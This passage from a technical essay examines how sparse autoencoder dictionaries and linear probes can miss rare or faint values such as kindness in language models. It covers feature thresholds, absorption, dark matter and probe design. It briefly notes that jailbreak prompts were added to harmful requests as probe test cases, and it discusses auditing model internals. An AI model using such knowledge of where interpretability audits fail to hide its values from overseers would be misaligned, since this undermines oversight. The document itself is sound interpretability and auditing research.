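| Common, faint value | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 25 | 0 |

When the sparsity penalty λ is close to zero, the rare value and the faint value are about equally easy to find. At λ = 0.5, the rare value is only slightly harder to find, but the faint one can't be found.

An auditor can lower λ only so far, because the sparsity penalty keeps the directions from being arbitrary. Even with λ near zero, learning a feature reduces reconstruction error in proportion to the square of the feature's strength. A feature a tenth as strong as another reduces the error by a hundredth as much each time it fires, so it must fire a hundred times as often to get a latent.

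Other kinds of dictionary have thresholds too. If the penalty is a fixed λ for each active latent, regardless of its strength, learning a feature lowers the loss by p(m² − λ), so the threshold is √λ. In a top-k autoencoder, the threshold is the strength of the k-th strongest entry on each input.

Real features vary in strength, so a dictionary can sometimes learn one that is usually weak. Suppose the concern usually has strength 0.1 but reaches 1 on one occasion in a hundred. At λ = 0.5, representing it would lower the loss by 0.75², or about 0.56, on each strong occasion, and a large dictionary could learn the direction from those occasions. The latent would still be inactive on the other ninety-nine.

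If a faint feature is always active at the same strength, the dictionary's constant offset b can include it without any penalty, so the feature gets no latent and leaves no reconstruction error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports a partial version of this in a simulation with two independent features and a dictionary with only one latent. The latent learned one feature correctly. The other, which had strength 1 and fired on 20 per cent of inputs, ended up in the offset with strength 0.2, where an auditor who reads only the latents would not see it.

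The formula does not include how much a value influences the model's choices, so a lightly weighted value is no harder to find than a heavily weighted one. A conditional value has p = 0, so the dictionary never learns a latent for it.

### How much larger the dictionary would have to be

If feature frequency falls with rank i as i^−(1+α), a feature a hundred times rarer than another ranks 100^(1/(1+α)) times later. At α = 0.5 this factor is about 22, so a dictionary just large enough to learn the more common feature must become about 22 times larger to learn the rarer one. If λ is near zero and all other features are at full strength, a feature that is equally frequent but a tenth as strong also requires a dictionary about 22 times larger. A feature that is both a hundred times rarer and a tenth as strong requires one about 460 times larger.

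These factors depend heavily on α, which nobody has measured directly. Michaud and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. They sorted the latents by how often they fire and measured how quickly frequency falls with rank. But they report slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and under their formula the slope should be −(1+α), which would make α negative. Taken at face value, these slopes mean that a feature a hundred times rarer is 500 to 3,200 times further down the ranking.

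Neither reading is reliable. Frequencies cannot keep falling that slowly forever, because the average number of active features would then be infinite. How often a latent fires is also only a rough guide to how often a feature occurs. Michaud and colleagues also estimate α from the rate at which language models improve with size, though they call this estimate highly speculative. Their range of 0.07 to 0.34 gives a factor between 31 and 74, so 22 may well be optimistic.

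### Common features that take many latents

Some features have more than one dimension. For instance, language models seem to represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Four latents, one for each direction along two axes, can reconstruct every point on a circle, even though latents can only fire positively. But a point halfway between two axes needs two active latents with a total strength of 1.41, while a single latent pointing straight at it would need a strength of only 1, so adding latents reduces the sparsity penalty.

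Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points from a circle. As they added latents, each one covered a shorter arc and the total loss kept falling slightly, until dozens of latents covered the circle. They call this tiling. They worry that a dictionary may reduce its loss more by tiling a common feature ever more finely than by learning a rare one.

To see when this happens, suppose that the loss on every feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents it has. In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, so the saving from the last latent, βp_i n_i^−(1+β), is the same for all of them. This gives

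n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

If β is greater than α, more latents on one feature soon stop being worthwhile, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, then γ is greater than 1 and the sum of i^−γ over all features is finite. The most frequent features then keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes, and the number of features found grows only as

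D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, this is N^0.7. A dictionary ten times larger finds five times as many features. To reach a feature a hundred times rarer, the dictionary must be about 80 times larger instead of 22.

A single feature of this kind can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most frequent feature could keep taking up latents in this way, while every other feature needed just one. With α = 0.5, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. A β of 0.05 gives roughly this number. The hundred-millionth latent on the common feature would still reduce the loss by 0.05 × (10⁸)^−1.05, or about 2 × 10^−10, and a frequency of i^−1.5 falls to that level at about the 2.9-millionth feature. About 97 million latents would therefore describe one feature in increasingly fine detail, and a value that ranked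 five-millionth in frequency would have no latent.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries are in this bad regime, because they don't know the true frequencies of features, which determine α, or the shapes of multi-dimensional features, which determine β. In their tests on artificial data, hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05 and could take up at least 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. Such variation is more realistic, because features fire with different intensities. The researchers think this is probably the strongest argument that real dictionaries avoid the problem.

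The researchers also looked for traces of tiling in Gemma Scope. If many latents had crowded onto one feature, they should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours, but few latents did. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had an almost identical neighbour. When the researchers checked these latents in one dictionary, the neighbours never fired.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give more reason for concern. They trained five kinds of dictionary on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, and examined concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour and the year. For each concept, they selected the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the set reconstructed it. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions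 needed to represent the concept. When the concept was the year, most dictionaries had some latents whose firing repeated every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

So real dictionaries spread a feature over more latents than it needs, despite the encouraging result on artificial data. The bad regime also requires the number of latents per feature to keep growing as dictionaries get larger, and Bhalla and colleagues' result doesn't show whether it does.

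Their finding also matters because kindness may itself vary along several dimensions, such as who needs help, how badly, and what the helper gives up. A dictionary could then divide it among several latents, each with only part of an already small saving. Even if the dictionary learned them all, an auditor who read them one at a time might see several narrow topics and miss the value they form together. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble such groups by looking for latents that fire together or systematically exclude each other. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. They still call the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make these patterns harder to detect.

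### When a feature has no latent of its own

A dictionary can also fail to learn a latent that fires whenever a frequent, strong feature is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in one of the Gemma Scope dictionaries that seemed to stand for words starting with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although a linear probe could read the first letter of "short" from the same activations. The dictionary had a separate latent for "short", and part of that latent's direction was the direction for starting with S. When the researchers removed that part, ablating the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

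The sparsity penalty explains this. "Short" always starts with S, so the features for "short" and "starts with S" are active together whenever the word appears. If both have strength 1 and are at right angles, representing them with two separate latents incurs a penalty of 2λ. One latent along the diagonal between them reconstructs the same activation with strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The dictionary therefore reduces the penalty by adding the general feature to the specific latent and switching the general latent off. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. They reproduced it in a simulation where the dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features, and they found it in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

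A general concern for weaker parties is the sort of feature that more specific ones could absorb. If the concern is active whenever the model reads about an injured child, the latent for injured children may include it. An auditor who had found a general latent for concern would see that it was inactive on those passages and might conclude that the model doesn't care there. If most of the other occasions for concern have their own latents too, a general latent would do little to reduce the training loss and may never form. The dictionary would then contain the concern only as small parts of latents that look like topics.

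Peng and colleagues argue that such features reappear in large enough dictionaries. In their dictionary with 512 latents, the latent for the prefix "a" was active on 96 per cent of inputs with the prefix "ab". With 2,048 latents the figure was 24 per cent, because latents for longer prefixes were active instead. With 131,072 latents it was 95 per cent, and "ab" also had its own latent. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents per text as the largest one, which suggests that the main cause was too strict a limit on them.

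The two results are compatible. The dictionaries of Peng and colleagues fix the number of active latents and don't penalize their strength, so once that number is high enough, merging two features has no benefit. Under a penalty on total strength, merging always reduces the penalty, even when the dictionary has spare latents. An auditor who hopes to avoid absorption by using a larger dictionary would also need to limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing their strength.

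A dictionary with too few latents mixes features for a different reason, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. In another of their simulations, a rarer feature fired only when a more common one did, and then only 20 per cent of the time. The dictionary's single latent learned the common feature with the rarer one mixed in, about a quarter as strongly, because this slightly wrong direction gives a lower average reconstruction error than the correct one. Features that tend not to fire together also mix, but with a negative sign. In dictionaries for Gemma-2-2b, hedging was by far the worst at 4,096 latents and below, but it was still present at 65,536. Absorption, by contrast, is worse in wider dictionaries.

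If kindness often but not always accompanies a polite tone, it could shift the politeness latent's direction toward kindness, yet the latent's strongest examples would still all be about politeness.

### The wrong number of active latents

The remaining choice is how many latents should be active on an average token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that a dictionary can learn the wrong features if this number is too high or too low, although researchers usually treat it as a matter of taste, to be traded off against reconstruction quality. The paper's simulation had 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. A dictionary with 11 active latents recovered every feature. With 18, it mixed some features together but still learned many correctly. With 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for the most frequent features were especially bad.

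The reconstruction error does not reveal this. When the researchers built a dictionary from the true features and allowed it only 5 active latents, its error was 4.88. The trained dictionary, with its mixed latents, had a lower error of 2.73, so anyone choosing between them by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct one. A smaller simulation suggests that even a slightly low limit on active latents can cause the problem. With two features active on average, the researchers started a dictionary at the correct solution and allowed it 1.8 active latents, and training moved it away from the true features.

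In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, probes that used only a few latents worked best when about 200 latents were active per token. Many published dictionaries have fewer than 100 active per token, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most dictionaries in common use are too sparse. They propose checking sparsity without labels by measuring how much the latents' directions overlap on average, since mixing features makes the directions more alike. In simulations, this overlap was lowest at the correct number of active latents. In Gemma-2-2b, it stayed nearly flat over a wide range, so the check is better at ruling out very sparse dictionaries than at finding the best setting.

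Allowing more active latents has a second advantage for an auditor looking for weak values, because it generally means a lower penalty and so a lower threshold for faint features. But with 750 active latents per token in Gemma-2-2b, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the number was too low for some and too high for others. A setting that gives clean latents for common, strong features may therefore be too strict for a faint one, and an auditor who doesn't know what the faint feature is can't check this directly.

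## How much dictionaries miss, and what the residue contains

A dictionary learns common, strong features first, but an auditor can't infer from this order how many features the dictionary leaves out. Nobody can count the omissions directly, because nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. Researchers have instead compared dictionaries with the information a model evidently contains, and have trained dictionaries on artificial data made from features they chose.

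### Places without a latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described dictionaries they had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had 34 million latents. Claude could list the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. About 13 of the 32 boroughs, none of them obscure, seemed to have no latent.

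In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Chris Olah, one of the company's founders, made a much larger estimate. His team had trained a dictionary that resolved 13 million features, including some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about where its streets cross. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. If each has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found, or more than a billion. He added that Claude could identify him, although the team was a long way from finding a "Chris Olah" feature.

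Olah called these unseen features dark matter. He thought they might be the vast majority of features, and that those below some frequency might be effectively impossible to find unless dictionary learning became far more efficient. By the estimates in the previous section, finding features a hundred times rarer would take a dictionary 22 to 3,200 times larger.

The argument holds only if a model has a separate feature for each thing it has learned about, which may be false. A model could represent a coffee shop by activating features for coffee, the neighbourhood and the words in the shop's name, and store the facts about the shop in its weights. A dictionary with those general features would then miss nothing. The dictionary for Claude may likewise have spread some London boroughs over several latents, as Bhalla and colleagues found with years. Olah's factor of a hundred is therefore a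 guess about how specific the model's features are. Anthropic asked readers to treat the post like thoughts a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

### Counting against a known list

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 artificial features, each with a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 active features. The most common features fired on about one activation in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000, a long-tailed distribution like the one features seem to have in language models. They then trained four leading dictionary designs on these activations, giving each dictionary exactly 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active ones.

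All four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but the top-k autoencoder recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. A feature counted as recovered if a latent pointed in nearly the same direction. Almost all of the recovered features were among the most frequent.

Variance explained looks so much better than recovery because common features supply most of the variance. The researchers spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten. If all features are about equally strong when active, the most frequent fraction q of them supplies a share of roughly

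1 − 10^(−4.3q)

of the activations' total squared length. For q = 0.08 this is 55 per cent. For q = 0.43 it is 98.6 per cent, which leaves 1.4 per cent for the remaining 57 per cent of the features. A dictionary could therefore lack more than half of the features and still explain nearly 99 per cent of the variance.

The top-k autoencoder had found roughly the most frequent 43 per cent of features, yet it explained only 71 per cent of the variance. Most of the residue probably came from mistakes about which of many overlapping features were active, since the rare features it lacked could not have accounted for most of it.

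Recovery also depended on the autoencoder's design, not only on how rare the features were. When Korznikov and colleagues gave every feature the same frequency, about one activation in 160, the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, matched 3 of the 3,200 features. It differs from the top-k design mainly in letting the number of active latents vary between activations around a fixed average. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that fixing the number for every activation leaves training less room to find another way to reconstruct the activations.

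Even the top-k design works well only with the right settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 artificial features. Top-k autoencoders recovered 98.4 per cent of the features with 20 active latents but only 23.4 per cent with 50.

The same experiment gives the survey's most hopeful result for finding rare features. Chen and colleagues' own method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups and pushes each group towards a different firing frequency, so that some latents can specialise in rare features. It recovered every feature when the groups' frequencies covered the true range, but only 3.9 per cent when the researchers set the range wrongly. An auditor looking for a value of unknown rarity would have to guess the range. Lamsiyah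 and colleagues point out that success on 128 artificial features is weak evidence of how the method ranks against others on real language models.

### Better reconstruction with worse features

Real features tend to occur together, and specific ones often depend on more general ones. Korznikov and colleagues left this out of their simulation, but *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes it in a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of these features form hierarchies like animal, dog and golden retriever, in which the specific feature can fire only when the general one does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features' directions overlap about as much as they would in a language model the size of Gemma-2-2b with a billion features, close to the number Olah had in mind for Claude.

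The dictionaries had 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than there were features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it and computed its F1 score, which is 1 for a detector with no false positives or false negatives. The best design averaged about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information about these features that the dictionaries failed to isolate.

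The dictionaries that rebuilt the activations best did not have the best latents. Matryoshka dictionaries had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. They have to rebuild each activation several times, using larger and larger portions of their list, which encourages them to put general features first. Matching-pursuit dictionaries, which choose their active latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor latents. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, the matching-pursuit dictionaries explained more of the variance but their latents matched the true features less well, because they were using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

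In a variation of the test relevant to faint values, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features vary more in strength. Every design then learned more accurate directions but became a less reliable detector, because weak activations were hard to distinguish from other features' leakage. This matches the previous section's calculation for a concern that is only occasionally strong. The test provides little evidence about very rare values, since even its rarest features fired on about one activation in 2,000.

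A dictionary can also miss features without leaving a noticeable residue. If the dictionary in the background section's example had directions for French text and for dogs, but none for the concern, it could rebuild the activation (3.06, 0.08) with no residue, as French with strength 3.06 and a dog with strength 0.08.

Plascencia (2026) found something similar on a larger scale in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. Plascencia trained 200 dictionaries of the original kind, which penalises total strength, on 256 artificial features in 64 dimensions. None recovered all the features. In the best of ten settings, an average of 3.6 per cent of the features had a closely matching latent. Yet reconstruction was almost perfect, with an error that works out at less than 0.2 per cent of the activations' squared length.

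Plascencia tried training for twice as long in one setting, and it made almost no difference. None of a further 3,300 runs with a more usual training procedure achieved full recovery either, although 1,100 of them used dictionaries with only 128 latents, which could not have succeeded. Increasing the dictionary size from 256 to 512 latents helped most, raising the share of matched features from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

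This failure is probably milder in language models. Plascencia's dictionaries had roughly 75 to 120 latents active at once, when only 4 to 8 features were actually active. In 64 dimensions, that many latents can rebuild almost any activation, whatever their directions are. Dictionaries for language models usually have far fewer active latents than the activations have dimensions, so arbitrary directions would not be enough. The simulation also used a design without the later improvements. Still, it shows that a dictionary can leave a small residue and miss nearly all the true features.

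The percentages from these simulations are not estimates for a language model, because researchers have to guess how many features a real model has, how strongly they are correlated and how much their directions overlap. The simulations also assume that every feature is a straight direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge these limits and warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate. They argue that a dictionary that fails even when its assumptions hold exactly has little chance of working on a real model. That is a reasonable warning, but a real model could also be easier in some respects, for instance if its features overlap less than 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions do.

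### Whether a good-looking latent is a feature

Researchers have no list of a real model's true features to compare latents with, so they rely on indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked these tests by applying them to dictionaries that had little opportunity to learn. They trained dictionaries with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. In one baseline, the directions stayed at their random starting values and only the encoder learned. In another, the encoder stayed random instead, except for the thresholds at which latents fire. A looser baseline let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above (identical directions have a similarity of 1, and directions at right angles have 0).

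The looser baseline came close to fully trained dictionaries on four standard tests. It explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the trained dictionaries. It scored 0.87 against their 0.90 on whether a written description of a latent predicts when the latent fires. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a named concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others. The baselines also produced latents with appealing descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

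However, the dictionaries in the looser baseline were only partly random and could learn a good deal. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

The baseline with fully random directions did worse on most tests. It explained 58 per cent of the variance and scored about 0.6 on changing facts, though at one setting it matched the trained dictionary on detecting concepts, where both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on dictionaries, which seems right. For an auditor, the results mean that a latent labelled "kindness" is weak evidence that the model has a kindness feature, and even weaker evidence that it values kindness. The detection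 test also used common concepts, such as professions, sentiment and news topics, so a dictionary could do well on it without learning any rare features.

Another way to check a latent is to train a second dictionary and see whether the latent appears again. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. They paired each latent with the most similar one in the reference, and counted it as shared only if both its direction and the encoder weights that make it fire had a similarity above 0.7.

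For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, the proportion of shared latents rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. In dictionaries of the original design, it rose from 28 to 47 per cent. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the reference, although most latents still had no close match. One pair with moderate similarity had one latent for medical topics, particularly cancer, and another for mathematical expressions and code.

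The reference is only another dictionary, so whether a latent is shared doesn't establish whether it is correct. Some of the agreement may also arise because the dictionaries started from the same random directions. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print suggest this, since the latents in each pair have the same position in both lists.

Ghosh and colleagues also summarise earlier research on dictionaries whose training differed only in the random starting point. Paulo and Belrose found that such dictionaries learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, those that change from run to run, contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that reappear across runs. An auditor may therefore do better to look for a stable subspace than for a stable individual feature.

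A latent for a weak value would contribute little to reconstruction almost by definition, so it could easily be one of the unstable ones. If it didn't appear in a second dictionary, that would be poor evidence that the value is absent. An auditor could train many dictionaries and pool the features they learn. If each had an independent 8 per cent chance of learning a given feature, there would be a 57 per cent chance that at least one of ten learned it. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because in the simulations dictionaries miss the same rare features for the same reason.

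### What the residue is made of

The term "dark matter" has two meanings in this research. Olah used it for features too rare for a dictionary to find. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses it for the variance a dictionary fails to explain, which is the residue. If the two were the same, an auditor could find the missing features by examining the residue.

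Whether rare features could even fill the residue depends on how quickly frequency falls with rank. Suppose a model has 1.3 billion features, all equally strong and with directions at right angles, and a dictionary has learned the 13 million most frequent. If frequency falls with rank i as i^−(1+α), the share of the squared length that belongs to the missing features is

Σ_{i > 13 million} i^−(1+α) / Σ_i i^−(1+α)

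where both sums stop at 1.3 billion. With α = 0.5 the share is 0.02 per cent, far too little to account for the 15 per cent that the trained dictionary above left unexplained. With α = 0.07, at the bottom of the range that Michaud and colleagues estimated from language-model scaling, it is about 11 per cent. Since nobody has measured α, the size of the residue does not settle what it contains.

Engels and colleagues looked at its structure instead. Consider what the residue would look like if it consisted only of missing features. If the features have directions d_i at right angles, then d_iᵀx is the strength z_i of feature i, and the residue e is

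e = Σ_{missing i} z_i d_i = (Σ_{missing i} d_i d_iᵀ) x

The matrix in brackets is the same for every input, so a fixed linear rule could predict the residue from the activation. Engels and colleagues tested how well this works for existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They collected about 247,000 activations, used 150,000 to fit the matrix B that best predicts e as Bx, and measured its accuracy on the rest.

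The linear rule typically predicted about half of the residue, though the figure ranged from 15 to 72 per cent across dictionaries. The predicted residue had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so the rule was not merely undoing shrinkage, which would have made the two point the same way.

The size of the residue was easier to predict than its direction. A linear probe on the activation predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the residue's squared length, and often more than 90 per cent. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

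Several results suggest that missing features are mainly in the linear part, Bx. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active latents left a smaller linear part, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size. Larger dictionaries contain more features, so the added features had probably been in the linear part.

Engels and colleagues also trained new dictionaries on the linear and nonlinear parts of one residue. The dictionary for the linear part left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the nonlinear part, and the linear part's latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences are small, so they only tentatively suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features.

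The nonlinear part affects the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Its cause is less clear. A better procedure for choosing the active latents reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so poor choices of latents explain little of it. The outputs of dictionaries for neighbouring parts of the network predicted somewhat more of it, between 4 and 14 per cent. Engels and colleagues suspect that some of it consists of nonlinear functions of features, which a dictionary of directions might never learn at any size. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that reconstruction error seems to level off above zero as dictionaries grow, and speculated that activations include a dense component that no sparse code can capture.

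An auditor who searches the residue should therefore begin with the linear part. But the evidence for this comes from fairly common inputs. A feature that fires on one token in a million would fire, on average, about 0.25 times in 247,000 activations, so it probably didn't affect any of these measurements.

The linear rule also depends on features having directions nearly at right angles, and separating rare features lowers the training loss least. Shi and colleagues' result in the background section showed that linear readouts do badly when features share space, so some rare features may be in the nonlinear part after all.

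Averages over many tokens hide rare features. If a dictionary completely misses a feature that has strength 3 and fires on one token in 100,000, the miss adds only 0.00009 to the average squared length of the residue. On the one token where the feature fires, it can add 9. An auditor would learn more from individual tokens with unusually large residues than from the overall variance explained. Dictionaries generally reconstruct most of those tokens poorly, though, so the useful signal is a residue much larger than expected from the activation. This check would be almost useless for a faint value, because its residue is small even when it fires.

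### Whether rare features matter less

Olah described rare features as possibly the vast majority, but added that they are "less important, since they're uncommon". This is fair when explaining how a model usually behaves. If a feature is active on a share p of tokens and changes the outcome by Δ when active, its average effect is pΔ. The features for two San Francisco coffee shops have similar Δ, so the feature for the more frequently mentioned shop matters more.

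For values, Δ can vary enormously. A person may decide only once in a career whether to report a dangerous practice at work, but whatever settles that decision matters more than their daily preference for tea or coffee. In a model that generates a trillion tokens, a feature active on one token in a billion is active a thousand times. If a few of those occasions are decisions about what to do with people who can no longer protect themselves, the feature could matter more than all of the model's knowledge of San Francisco, and the kindness Christiano describes might need to affect only one such decision.

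There is even some reason to expect that rare features matter more when they are active. Suppose that keeping a feature costs the network c, because the feature interferes with others or takes up capacity. Training then preserves the feature only if pΔ is at least c, with Δ here measuring how much the feature improves the model's predictions. The feature must therefore have

Δ ≥ c/p

so one that is a thousand times rarer than another must help a thousand times as much on each occasion to justify the same cost. The cost is probably lower for rare features, though, because they seldom interfere with anything, and this weakens the argument. It also says nothing about a value that arose as a side effect of training on something else and never had to justify its cost at all.

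Even where a rare feature matters, the loss used to train a dictionary does not include Δ, so an auditor who cares about a particular rare value has to target it some other way, for example by choosing the text on which the dictionary trains. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this kind of specialised sampling improves access to rare concepts, but the auditor must have some idea of what to look for before choosing the text.

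## Searching for a named value with probes and specialised dictionaries

An auditor who already suspects a particular value can look for it directly with a probe. A probe is trained only to detect the labelled property, so the value's feature doesn't have to compete with unrelated concepts for a place in a dictionary. But the auditor has to name the value and write inputs that evoke it.

### Writing inputs that evoke a value

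To probe for weak kindness, the auditor could write pairs of decisions that differ only in whether a weaker party stands to lose. For example, the model plans a night-time delivery and can save ten seconds by driving past a hospital ward in one version and an empty warehouse in the other. The auditor runs the model on several hundred such pairs and records the activation at one layer, on the last token before the model answers. The simplest probe's weights are the average activation for the hospital versions minus the average for the warehouse versions. Logistic regression instead finds the weights that best predict which version each activation came from.

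The auditor then tests the probe on pairs it was not trained on. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random positive input a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to 113 tasks, such as telling whether a headline made the front page. Some test pairs should also come from contexts unlike those in training, such as a landlord's decision or a move in a video game, because a probe trained only on deliveries may have learned something about hospitals rather than the value.

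What a probe detects also depends on whose behaviour its training inputs contain. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for two properties. For spam, the model read emails that other people had written. For honesty, they used a benchmark in which the model first answers neutral questions, to establish what it believes, and is then pressured into a false answer. They took the activations from the false answer. A kindness probe built like the spam probe would detect kindness in any text, including the kindness of a character in a novel, while one built from the model's own decisions, like the honesty probe, would come closer to detecting a value of the model's own.

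Even that probe might detect only that the model represents the hospital, which the model could do without giving the patients' sleep any weight. As with any probe, only an intervention could show whether it gives their sleep weight.

### Politeness, sentiment and the topic of helping

Training picks up whatever separates the two sets of inputs, whether or not the auditor intended it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. In an early version of their data, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a latent for question marks was among the best at telling the sets apart. Kantamneni and colleagues found that their examples of AI-written text tended to end in a full stop, while the human-written ones tended to end in a space.

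For kindness, the obvious confounds are politeness, positive sentiment and the topic of helping. The auditor can test for each with examples that separate it from concern for others. A mechanic who rudely orders a stranger out of a car with cut brakes should score high. A bank's courteous refusal to help a tenant, a fan's joy at winning the cup and an encyclopedia entry on charities should all score low.

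Smith and colleagues built some of their hard cases by keeping a harmful request word for word and changing the task around it, for example by asking the model only to count the words. They also added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, to harmful requests. They left some of these alterations out of the training data and used them only to test the probe. An auditor could put a plea for help inside a word-counting task in the same way, though the correct label is less obvious, because a kind reader might well feel for someone while counting the words of their letter.

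One existing probe is close to the kindness example. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports an AUC of 1.0 for a probe that detects empathy in text. The score stayed at 1.0 after the researchers removed 41 words such as "compassion" from the test texts, so the probe wasn't just detecting keywords, though it could still depend on tone. As a control, the researchers also scored 100 random directions. Their AUCs averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so many random directions must have separated the texts fairly well, whether the empathetic texts scored higher or lower. Either the test set was very small, or the two kinds of text differed along many directions, not all of which need be due to empathy.

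Another check is to run the finished probe over ordinary text and read the passages where it scores highest. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens, it scored highest on punctuation.

The named value may also correspond to several directions. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) describes separate but partly overlapping vectors for three components of empathy: reacting emotionally, interpreting what someone feels, and asking about it. A single probe for "kindness" could average several components and represent none of them well. Given Soares's point that kindness has many versions, an auditor would do better to write separate inputs for each version that matters, such as respecting people's stated wishes and protecting them from harm.

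### How many examples a faint feature needs

An auditor who writes the inputs largely solves the problem of rarity, because a feature that fires on one token in ten million of web text can be active in every example. Faintness is still a problem.

Suppose a feature adds m to the activation along its direction u on every positive input and nothing on the negative ones. Everything else in the activation counts as noise, with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. With n examples per class, the difference between the class averages is

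w = m u + ε

where ε is the remaining noise. Each average has noise of variance σ²/n in every dimension, so their difference has 2σ²/n, and over d dimensions the squared length of ε comes to about 2dσ²/n. The feature's part of w is longer than the noise only if

m² > 2dσ²/n, which means n > 2dσ²/m²

At exactly that number of examples, w has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the true direction.

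Showing only that the two classes differ takes fewer examples. If the auditor trains on n examples per class, tests on another n, and noise still dominates w, the test averages differ along w by about nm²/(2σ²√d) standard errors. This difference reaches 2 standard errors when n = 4√d σ²/m², so the number of examples needed grows with √d rather than d.

The last column of the table is for an auditor who knows the feature's direction exactly. The AUC for a single activation is then Φ(m/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The figures are for d = 4,096, a common size for activation vectors.

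| Strength of the feature | Examples per class to detect a difference | Examples per class to estimate the direction | AUC with the direction known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 30 | 910 | 0.98 |
| σ | 260 | 8,200 | 0.76 |
| 0.1σ | 26,000 | 820,000 | 0.53 |

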